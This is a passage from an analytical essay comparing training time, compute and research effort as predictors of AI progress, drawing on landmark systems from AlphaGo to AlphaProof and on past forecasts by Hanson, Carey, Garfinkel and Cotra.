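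### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was only weak evidence in his dispute with Yudkowsky, which was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Hanson had never doubted that AI could improve quickly in narrow domains.

Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and he expected broadly capable AI to require them too. AlphaGo Zero, however fast it learned, was therefore little evidence about how many tools were still missing.

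Hanson also wrote that progress averaged over all domains had been slow, and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates. That estimate now looks much too long, because language models have become useful for a wide range of work within a few years. They also have fairly simple designs, which supports Yudkowsky's position.

Other developments favour Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence that AI can do without human knowledge, but notes that GPT-4 and similar models learned from a large share of everything people have written. They also needed enormous amounts of compute, whereas Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms to matter far more. The review puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, but gives neither man a clear win on the importance of human knowledge.

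### The same nine hours as evidence for slow progress

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. To argue that progress would be slow, they contrasted AlphaZero, which played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, with the self-driving company Waymo, which had worked for 14 years without matching human drivers.

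They attributed the difference to the time and money that practice takes. A chess program can play games for almost nothing, but a driving program needs real cars on real roads, which takes years and billions of dollars. Simulation helps only as far as it matches reality, and a good model of reality is much of what the program has to learn.

The two readings of AlphaZero are compatible. When each round of learning depends on the last,

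elapsed time = number of rounds in sequence × time per round

AlphaZero's chess training made 700,000 updates to the network's weights at about 22 per second, which took about nine hours. If each update had needed a minute of fresh experience, training would have taken 16 months, and at one update per day it would have taken about 1,900 years. A better method might need far fewer updates, but a forecaster who wants to apply the nine-hour figure to another field still has to estimate how many updates that field would need and how long each would take.

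Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought training time would be a serious obstacle because people learn skilled work through 20 to 30 years of practice, with each step building on earlier ones. They gave a 40% chance that researchers would find a way for AI to learn such work much faster. Their argument has proved weak for programming and mathematics, which language models have learned largely from existing text and from exercises that a computer can check. It is still relevant to skills that require slow physical trials.

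### Training time or engineering time

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer noted that AlphaZero had gone from no knowledge of chess to beating the best human players in history in less than two hours. A commenter called training time "a deeply misleading metric", because DeepMind had run many tests to get the set-up right. The commenter thought counting the total engineering time would be most honest.

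The writer answered that the choice between training time and engineering time depends on what one wants to know. Training time shows how quickly a system can pass human level once somebody has built it, while engineering time shows that building it is a massive project. The writer also conceded that it was unclear how well current algorithms would apply to more complex tasks.

The commenter's measure is better for forecasting when a comparable system will exist in a new field, because it includes the years of work that led to the nine-hour run.

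Training time is more useful for estimating how much warning people will have once a run is under way. Developers can test a partly trained model, but only if the run lasts long enough. With weekly tests, they could examine a model about 12 times during a 90-day run, but a nine-hour run would end before the first test. Outside inspectors would have a similar problem, since a monthly visit to a data centre could easily miss a run that lasted a week.

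A short training run doesn't always produce a surprising result. By the time AlphaZero learned Go in 34 hours, the public had known about earlier superhuman Go programs for more than a year.

### How many experiments fit in a year

Run length also affects research speed, because researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. The number of rounds they can complete in a year is

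rounds per year = 365 / (days per run + days between runs)

The table compares researchers who take a day to study each result and prepare the next run with AI agents that take an hour.

| Length of each run | Rounds per year, one day between runs | Rounds per year, one hour between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 265 | 876 |
| 7 days | 46 | 52 |
| 90 days | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The faster agents more than triple the number of rounds when runs take nine hours, but make almost no difference when runs take 90 days. An AI system that could design experiments instantly would still have to wait for the results, so long runs limit how quickly AI can improve AI.

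Researchers reduce this problem by doing most experiments on small models, which train in hours or days. They then need long runs only for questions they can't settle with small models, such as whether an improvement still works at full scale.

Running experiments in parallel also saves time, but it can require many more of them. Suppose a new method involves three design choices, each with ten options, and the best option for each choice depends on the choices before it. Researchers who settle one choice at a time need three rounds and 30 runs. Finishing in a single round means testing every combination, which takes 1,000 runs. With six choices, settling them one at a time takes 60 runs, and testing every combination takes a million.

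Testing every combination also requires knowing all the options in advance, but a failed run often suggests an idea that nobody had considered. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of an AI chef, which could test many ingredient ratios at once but, to refine its technique after each of a hundred soufflés, would have to wait for each one to bake.

### If every generation needs a new training run

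*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough research note, examines how training time would affect a feedback loop in which AI takes over AI research. It assumes that progress would accelerate if new algorithms took effect immediately, and then adds the time needed to train each new model.

In the first calculation, algorithmic efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. For the overall pace of progress to double, training runs must also take half as long. One more doubling of efficiency allows this, because developers can then train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. The total rises from about five doublings to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

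Retraining slows acceleration more if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of research without retraining, two doublings would be needed with it.

This calculation assumes that training runs shorten gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought's second model starts when AI has fully automated AI research, with efficiency doubling about once a month. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite capability, though in reality capability would reach some limit that the model doesn't include.

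| Doublings of efficiency that double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The length of the largest training runs when AI automates research could greatly affect how fast AI progresses afterward. Starting with 100-day runs makes that progress take about three times as long as it would without retraining, and starting with 30-day runs makes it take about twice as long.

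The 20% estimate depends on spreading the training over enough chips to shorten it. If communication between chips prevents that, retraining could slow progress much more. Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run an existing model, don't require training a new model from scratch. These can take effect almost immediately, and the retraining columns don't include them.

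### The longest useful training run

A training run can also be too long. A developer who starts early gets more training time but has to use the chips and methods available at the start, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out the run length at which these two effects balance.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the most effective compute by a certain date. Chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and the developer can't change either during the run. If the run lasts L years, it has to start L years before the date, when chips and algorithms are worse by a factor of e^(−gL). The effective compute is therefore proportional to

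L × e^(−gL)

The slope of this curve is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL). It is positive when L is below 1/g and negative when L is above it, so the best length is

L = 1/g

Epoch AI later updated the inputs, estimating that algorithms improve threefold per year and computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold. These estimates give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and L = 1/1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. At that length, starting a month later would shorten training by about 12% and gain about 12% from better chips and algorithms, so the two effects cancel.

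Epoch AI's 90% interval for the best length of a training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and the result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. With the 1.57-fold yearly gain from the experiments on small models, the best length would be 16 months. With Epoch AI's broader estimate of a tenfold yearly gain, it would be 4.6 months.

Missing the best length by a few months costs little. The formula gives these results for different runs with the same finishing date:

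| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A developer who trains for three months instead of 8.6 gives up a third of the possible effective compute, but can use the chips for something else during the other 5.6 months. That may be worthwhile for a company with many experiments waiting to run.

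In Sevilla and colleagues' model, the best length for a training run was 3.6 years when better hardware was the only reason to wait. Adding the slower algorithmic progress they assumed in 2022 reduced it to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets reduced it to 6.5 months. A calculation added in May 2026 gives 10.2 months. It assumes that developers can buy better chips during the run as more money arrives, but must keep the algorithms they started with.

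The model doesn't suit developers who rent a small share of the available chips, because they have a reason to wait as long as possible and then rent a very large number for a short time.

Faster algorithmic progress also makes long runs less worthwhile. If efficiency doubled every month, as in Forethought's second model, the best training run length would drop to about six weeks. Developers would then have good reason to abandon 100-day runs, and the delay from retraining would probably fall between the values in the last two columns of Forethought's table.

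Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in compute would slow from 4.2-fold to about threefold per year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

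### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

In 2023, a participant in a mentorship programme between Epoch AI and a Harvard student group tested the model against 95 past training runs. The longest had lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which ruled out the strictest version of the limit (then 5.4 months) but was consistent with the others.

The data gave little sign that developers were making the trade-off in the model. The average run used a GPU two and a half years out of date, which roughly doubled the cost of each operation. If developers were balancing training time against better hardware, longer runs should have used less cost-effective chips than shorter runs from the same year. The data showed no such pattern, except in 2016, which had only four runs.

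One reason is that the model assumes smooth improvement, but new chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains openly available models, also said they didn't plan around future chips or algorithms because these were too hard to predict. The study concluded with more than 95% confidence that the model did not describe how researchers had chosen run lengths, but still found its upper limits plausible.

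An Epoch AI researcher later replied that developers mainly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year to hold as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

Pressure to release early also makes training runs shorter, which is a reasonable defence of the limit but means the formula can't predict the length of a particular run. A forecaster can use the formula to question a plan for a three-year run, but would do better to predict the length of the next run from the lengths of recent ones.

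### Waiting periods in proposed laws

Some policy proposals now set limits in elapsed time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included "speed limits" on AI self-improvement among five principles for legislation. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time.

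If each generation of models took a 90-day training run, a 14-day wait after each run before the next could start would reduce the maximum number of generations per year from 4.1 to 3.5. A 90-day wait would reduce it to 2.0. The effect would be larger with shorter runs. If runs took one week, a 90-day wait would cut the maximum from 52 generations per year to fewer than four, however many chips the developer had.

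## Landmark results compared on all three measures

The table below compares ten well-known results. R marks a figure the developer reported, and E marks an estimate. The compute column includes self-play for every system that used it. All the researcher-year figures are estimates. For all but AlphaZero and KataGo, the estimate is the number of people credited times a rough project length, assuming each person spent 20–50% of their time on the project.

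| Result | Training time | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Researcher-years (E) | What followed within about three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 29 days (R) | 50 GPUs (R) | at least 2 × 10^21 (E) | 8–20 (20 people, 2 years) | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and superhuman open-source Go programs |
| AlphaZero, chess (2017) | 9 hours (R) | 5,064 TPUs (R) | 10^22 (E) | 0.5–9 | A volunteer reproduction that won a computer chess cup; MuZero, which learned games without their rules |
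| KataGo (2019) | 19 days (R) | up to 28 GPUs (R) | 2 × 10^21 (E) | 0.5–2 (one author) | Stronger Go networks, after far more training |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | 180 days over 10 months (R) | GPUs, number varied | 7–9 × 10^22 (E) | 13–31 (25 people, 2.5 years) | A stronger rerun with a fifth of the compute; a robot hand trained with the same code |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 44 days (R) | 384 TPUs (R) | 1–3 × 10^23 (E) | 25–63 (42 people, 3 years) | A weaker StarCraft program with far less compute |
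| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 11 days (R) | 64 TPUs (R) | 3 × 10^21 (E) | 14–34 (34 people, 2 years) | Academic reproductions, larger protein models and a database of 200 million predicted structures |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95 days (E) | about 25,000 GPUs (E) | 2.1 × 10^25 (E) | 84–210 (280 people, 1.5 years) | Several rivals, including DeepSeek-V3 with a sixth of the compute |
| Swift (2023) | 50 minutes (R) | 1 GPU (R) | at most 5 × 10^16 (E) | 2–6 (6 people, 2 years) | Another group's drone, which beat former champions in an official competition |
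| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 54 days (E) | 2,048 GPUs (R) | 3.3 × 10^24 (E) | 24–60 (200 people, 7 months) | The reasoning model R1, a month later |
| AlphaProof (2024) | "weeks" (R) | 180,000 TPU-days in total (R) | 1–7 × 10^24 (E) | 18–46 (46 people, 2 years) | Better results at the next olympiad, in hours; provers costing under $100 per problem |

The AlphaGo Lee figures are minimums because they come from DeepMind's January 2016 paper, and the version that beat Lee Sedol two months later was stronger.

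Leaving out self-play lowers the compute totals most for programs that search before each move, as AlphaZero did. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not search before acting, so playing took roughly a third as much compute as learning.

KataGo used search, and Epoch AI lists its training compute as only 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. But 12,300 GPU-hours, the time KataGo took to train, would amount to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP at normal utilisation. Epoch AI's figure therefore probably leaves out self-play, as its figure for AlphaZero seems to.

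### Three runs of about 90 days

Three of the models in Epoch AI's data trained for almost the same time:

| Model | Training time | Training compute | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3-R (2021) | 94 days | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95 days | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 90 days | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s |

Grok 3 used about 146,000 times as much compute as StyleGAN3-R, an image generator from NVIDIA and Aalto University, but trained for four fewer days. One server with eight V100 GPUs could sustain StyleGAN3-R's average training speed, while matching Grok 3's would take more than 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, the training times are elapsed time rather than GPU-hours, so different units do not explain the gap.

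Training runs that use the same amount of compute can also take very different amounts of time. Meta's protein model ESM2-15B and Google's image model CoCa each used about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, but ESM2-15B trained for 60 days and CoCa for five.

Grok 3 took an ordinary amount of time to train, but it was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

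### AlphaStar and the cost of a league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players manage an economy and hundreds of units while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's official ladder.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, which alone put it above 84% of players. Twelve agents then trained in a league. Ordinary self-play in StarCraft can cycle through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. To avoid this, three main agents trained against both old and new opponents, and nine "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The main agents were in the top 0.5% of players after 27 days and the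 top 0.15% after 44 days.

Each agent used 32 TPUs, or 384 in all. Each TPU was probably an eight-core device rather than a single chip, because the writer gwern quotes a passage from the paper's methods in which 16 such devices chose the moves for each agent. If the other 16 did the learning, 384 such devices at Google's stated peak of 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s could perform 6.1 × 10^23 operations in 44 days, or 1.8–3.1 × 10^23 at 30–50% utilisation. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 × 10^23 would fit the learning half alone. All these totals exclude the computation for running the games, which used the equivalent of about 50,000 ordinary processor cores.

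News reports are an unreliable source for AlphaStar's simulated experience. HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* gives 200 years of play for the 44-day run. But a DeepMind statement quoted by bit-tech gives up to 200 years per agent for an earlier version, which trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs per agent. Training time rose threefold between the two versions, and TPU time per agent rose sixfold.

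A year after the AlphaStar paper, *TStarBot-X* (2020) described a StarCraft program that could compete with expert players after training with orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar. Its developers had to change the training method to achieve this, so their program is only weak evidence that AlphaStar itself could by then be reproduced with much less computation.

Vinyals and colleagues hoped their StarCraft work would also help with personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics, which they described as problems with a similar structure. The assistants that became popular three years later were language models, and league training contributed little to them.

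### AlphaFold 2's borrowed half-century

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Training it took 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of what AlphaZero used for chess. The first AlphaFold used about 10^20 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Compute therefore rose 30-fold between the two versions, while training time only doubled, from 5 days to 11.

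The estimate of 14–34 researcher-years covers only DeepMind's work after the first AlphaFold. The system also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over five decades. Even at one month of work per structure, determining them would have taken about 14,000 researcher-years. Anyone hoping to apply the method elsewhere in biology would have needed to check whether a comparable collection existed.

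Where it did, progress was quick. Academic groups published a similar system in 2021 and retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch in 2022. Later models went beyond single proteins, usually with more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and drug-like molecules, took 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP and 20 days. It came out three and a half years after AlphaFold 2 and used about 14 times the compute.

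### Swift's 50 minutes

Swift is an autonomous racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time by half a second.

The control network trained for 50 minutes on one workstation with an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU. Here the short run also used little compute. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.3 × 10^16 FLOP matches 50 minutes at half the GPU's peak speed. That is probably too high, because the network has only about 21,000 weights and practised for 100 million simulated steps. If it and a second network used in training each learned from every step ten times, they needed about 3 × 10^14 operations. Most of the 50 minutes probably went into simulating the flight.

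That simulator was the expensive part, in labour rather than computing. It modelled the propellers, air resistance, battery voltage and motor controller, partly from measurements of real flights. A network trained on it still could not race reliably, because real cameras and real air differ from simulated ones. The team therefore:

1. flew the drone for about 50 seconds, with an external motion-capture system recording its true position
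2. measured how far the drone's own position estimates and movements departed from the simulation
3. added those errors to the simulator
4. trained the network for another 20 million steps, which at the same speed would take 10 minutes

The 50 minutes also exclude the training of a separate network that found the gates in the camera image.

Research on the problem went back to the first autonomous drone race, in 2016. At a 2019 competition, the two best teams still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. Later systems flew at expert speed but relied on outside cameras to track the drone. Swift raced without outside cameras, but it still needed the course to look as it had in training and could not recover from a crash.

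Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* reports that Guido de Croon, a drone researcher at Delft University of Technology, thought the next step should be a drone that can win in any setting, which would require coping with wind, changing light, less distinct gates and other drones.

De Croon's own laboratory took a large step in that direction 20 months later, in April 2025, when its drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi. The drone flew at up to 95.8 km/h and beat 13 other AI teams and then human finalists, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* adds that three of those it beat were former world champions and that it had a single forward-looking camera. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) traces the winning AI to research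 in one of its own laboratories a few years earlier.

The next milestone after Swift took almost two years and came from a group that already had long experience with drones. If compute had been the obstacle, thousands of people could have built a better system within weeks.

### AlphaProof's three days per problem

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method to write mathematical proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

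Students have two sessions of four and a half hours each. After people had translated the problems into Lean, DeepMind's systems solved one within minutes but took up to three days on the others. The one solved within minutes was probably the geometry problem, which took AlphaGeometry 2 19 seconds. The three problems AlphaProof solved included the hardest of the contest, which five of 609 students solved.

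The three days included some training. AlphaProof generated variations of a contest problem, tried to prove them, and learned from its successes until it could prove the original. This makes it harder than usual to separate the training run from the use of the trained model.

DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, collect the computing figures from that article:

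| Stage | TPU-days |
|---|---|
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 |
| Main training by trial and error | 80,000 |
| Further training on each test problem | 500 |

If a three-day olympiad problem took the full 500 TPU-days, about 170 TPUs worked on it at once. Kripner and Straka assume these were Google's v6e chips, which have a peak of 9.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 30–50% utilisation, a single problem would then take 1.2–2.0 × 10^22 operations, more than AlphaZero's whole chess run. But Google had announced the v6e only two months before the olympiad, so some of the work may have used slower chips. The range in the main table allows for this.

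After the 2024 result, the blog post *alphaproof and the imo* questioned whether such systems could do more than grind out straightforward solutions, but added that AlphaProof might surprise people in 2025. The surprise came instead from an advanced version of Google's Gemini, which in July 2025 solved five of that year's six problems within the students' time limit, writing in ordinary language rather than Lean. In November, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) also reported solving five without Lean.

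Lean provers reached the same score. Seed-Prover 1.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, solved five of the 2025 problems in July, but only in its most compute-intensive mode. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a December version that solved five with less compute. It took from under a minute to 16.5 hours on each problem and used about 20 days of H20 GPU time per problem.

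PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, allows a better comparison because the two olympiads had different problems. AlphaProof solved 56% of the set with 500 TPU-days per problem. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88% with 10 GPU-days per problem, a 50-fold reduction in chip time. The reduction in operations could be 300-fold, since Seed-Prover's H20 GPUs are slower than AlphaProof's v6e TPUs. These comparisons exclude the compute used to train the large language model that ByteDance started from. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that by January 2026 a prover called Aleph had solved 668 of 672 problems at an average of $68 each. AlphaProof's 500 TPU-days per problem would cost $12,000 even at $1 per TPU-hour.

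Researchers then turned to unsolved problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system, cost up to $100 per research-level problem. In October, *h1* (2026) compared the success rates of its own prover and AlphaProof Nexus at a given cost on six problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős.

NanoProof, another low-compute successor to AlphaProof, was less capable. Kripner and Straka built it on the same principles with about 1/63,000 of AlphaProof's total compute, a total that includes the compute AlphaProof used on its test problems. NanoProof solved half of an easier benchmark but cannot yet solve olympiad problems. It also learned from problems that another project had already translated into Lean.

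### What each measure suggested, and what came

Three hypothetical forecasters each saw one figure for each result when it came out. The first uses training time to estimate how soon others will follow. The second uses compute to judge who could repeat the result. The third expects a comparable result in a new field to take about as much research effort.

| Result | Time: others follow within | Compute: who can repeat it | Effort: needed in a new field | What came |
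|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Months | Well-funded laboratories | A team for two years | Cheaper replication and transfer |
| AlphaZero | Days | A few companies | A team for months | Replication by volunteers; transfer to mathematics after seven years |
| KataGo | Weeks | Many universities | One person for a year | Neither |
| OpenAI Five | A year | A few companies | A team for years | Cheaper replication by OpenAI; transfer to a robot hand |
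| AlphaStar | Months | A few companies | A large team for years | Partial replication |
| AlphaFold 2 | Weeks | Well-funded laboratories | A team for years, plus data | Replication and transfer to other molecules |
| GPT-4 | Months | A handful of companies | Hundreds of people | Cheaper replication and transfer to longer tasks |
| Swift | Hours | Almost anyone | A small team for years | Transfer to harder races |
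| DeepSeek-V3 | Months | Dozens of companies | A large team for months | Transfer to step-by-step reasoning |
| AlphaProof | Weeks | A handful of companies | A team for years | Cheaper replication and transfer to research problems |

Forecasts based on wall-clock training time are least accurate for the shortest runs. AlphaZero trained for nine hours and Swift for 50 minutes, so a forecaster using this measure would expect their results to spread almost immediately, but the main follow-ups took a year or more. GPT-4 took 95 days to train, yet Google announced a rival, Gemini Ultra, nine months after GPT-4's release.

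The second forecaster, who relies on compute, is usually right about who could repeat a result at first, but too pessimistic about later years. This forecaster could not have predicted from compute that, 17 months after the olympiad, a prover would beat AlphaProof on PutnamBench with a fiftieth of the chip time. The forecaster would also have been too optimistic about Swift, since almost anyone could afford the run but few had the simulator or the skills.

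The third forecaster does best on Swift and AlphaFold 2, provided that the earlier work counts. With AlphaZero, its success depends entirely on how different the new field is from the old one. The same team needed hardly any extra effort to apply the method to another board game, but applying it to mathematics took dozens of people, a language model and a million translated problems. KataGo shows that low effort doesn't guarantee transfer. One person could improve a known method for Go, but much of the saving was specific to Go or to programs very like KataGo.

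### How the rankings compare

The three measures agree on the extremes more than these mismatches suggest. GPT-4 is first in compute and effort and second in training time, while Swift is last in time and compute and near the bottom in effort. Leaving out AlphaProof, whose "weeks" are too vague to rank, and using the midpoint of each range gives these rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

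| Measures compared | Rank correlation, nine results |
|---|---|
| Compute and researcher-years | 0.83 |
| Training time and compute | 0.73 |
| Training time and researcher-years | 0.65 |

Without GPT-4 and Swift, the correlation between training time and compute drops to 0.54. AlphaZero ranks second from last in time but fifth of nine in compute, while AlphaGo Lee ranks fifth in time and eighth in compute. With so few results, one different choice could change any of these numbers noticeably.

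The three measures can rank the results in a similar order and still differ greatly in range. From the smallest value to the largest, training time varies by a factor of about 5,000, compute by about 400 million, and researcher-years by only about 100.

These ten results are not a random sample. Half come from DeepMind, and six are programs for games or races, where a computer can score every attempt. Some are famous because they were large, and others, such as KataGo and DeepSeek-V3, because they cost unusually little to train, which distorts any correlation between the measures. All ten also succeeded. If a hundred teams each train a system for nine hours on a new problem and one gets a remarkable result, a table of landmarks will include only that one.

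## How forecasts based on each measure have turned out

Forecasts that gave dates or growth rates are a better test of these measures than ten famous successes, and several are now old enough to score. The successes can't show which measure predicts best, because nobody used them to make forecasts in advance.

In 2016 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed a way to do the scoring. AlphaGo had just beaten the European champion Fan Hui in all five of their formal games, and many people called it a sudden jump. Brundage argued that a forecaster should first work out what to expect given the hardware, data and effort behind a program, and only then ask whether the program was ahead of the trend. AlphaGo had unusual amounts of all three:

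- Its largest version played on 280 GPUs and 1,920 ordinary processors. Changing the hardware alone moved the program from about 2,200 Elo, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional one.
- It had learned from a large collection of human games.
- DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program.

Brundage thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the unadjusted trend, but nobody had built an adjusted trend to compare it with. AlphaGo played on the 280 GPUs, but DeepMind trained it on 50, so an adjustment for training compute would have been smaller.

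The unadjusted trend had done well on its own. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the past progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only a year too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had expected it to take about another decade. A more elaborate measure therefore has to compete with a straight line on a calendar. A fair test sets three conditions:

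- **Forecasters know the measure when they make the forecast.** A compute estimate that appears a year after a model's release comes too late.
- **It predicts results that played no part in fitting it.** With enough adjustable numbers, almost any formula can match the past.
- **It does better than the calendar date.** Nearly everything in AI has grown since 2012, so almost any growing quantity will seem to predict progress.

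### Training time

The length of leading developers' training runs has grown 1.4-fold per year since 2020, while their models improved. If shorter runs were a sign of progress, the runs should have become shorter. Epoch AI estimated the trend from 38 language models, each among the five largest by compute when it was released, with a 90% interval of 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold. Over five years, this rate makes runs more than five times as long. METR's time horizons, doubling every seven months, grew about 380-fold in the same time.

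The opposite rule, that longer training runs predict better models, would have worked better over those years. But training time is only one factor in compute, and this opposite rule would have placed Grok 3 slightly below GPT-4.

Few people have based a dated forecast on training time. Yudkowsky drew a lesson from AlphaGo Zero's three days of training but attached no date to it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that slow training would hold AI back, but their forecast runs to 2043, so it cannot be judged yet.

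### Two readings of the 2018 compute trend

OpenAI's finding that compute in the largest runs was doubling every few months led quickly to forecasts. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford such growth:

1. The largest project, AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs.
2. Compute was growing tenfold per year, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest project was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
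3. A large technology company might spend $20 billion on one project. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of the country's annual output, as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project.
4. Companies would reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Much cheaper specialised hardware could add another 3 to 4 years.

Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident, and told a US congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for the next five years with existing kinds of hardware.

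The table shows both projections converted to FLOP. The training compute figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

| If the trend had continued | What happened |
|---|---|
| A run of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP by spring 2022 | GPT-4, a year later, used about a fiftieth of that |
| A run of 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2023 (Brockman's five years) | GPT-4 used about 1/1,100 of that |
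| A $20 billion project by 2022 or early 2023 | Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025 |
| Enough compute by early 2022 to simulate a brain for 18 years, on a middle estimate (5.7 × 10^26 FLOP) | Grok 3 reached about 60% of that in February 2025 |

Carey's limit was an upper bound, so the early slowdown doesn't contradict it, but the bound was loose. The cost of the largest runs rose about 50-fold in seven years, or tenfold every four years, and growth slowed long before the money ran out.

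The forecast's accuracy also depends on how one counts AlphaGo Zero's compute. Carey's starting figure includes self-play, which gives a doubling time of about nine months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, so the forecast fails. Epoch AI's starting figure is much lower and gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, which makes the projected pace almost right.

Ben Garfinkel drew a different lesson from the same data in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. He argued that if compute had grown faster than people realised, then each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. He therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level, unless something major changed. He pointed out that people in other sciences usually treat fast-rising research spending as a bad sign.

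Compute growth slowed, as both expected, but AI progress did not. Garfinkel's reasoning depended on knowing how much progress the earlier compute had produced, which was hard to judge in 2018 from image classifiers and game programs. His narrower point still holds, that forecasters can't predict when AI will gain an ability from the growth rate of compute alone, because they also have to know how much compute the ability requires.

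### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can. Cotra made several rough estimates based on biology, including one from the computing power of the human brain and another from all the brains in evolutionary history. Cotra then took a weighted average of them, forecast how fast effective compute would grow, and calculated when it would reach the required level. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

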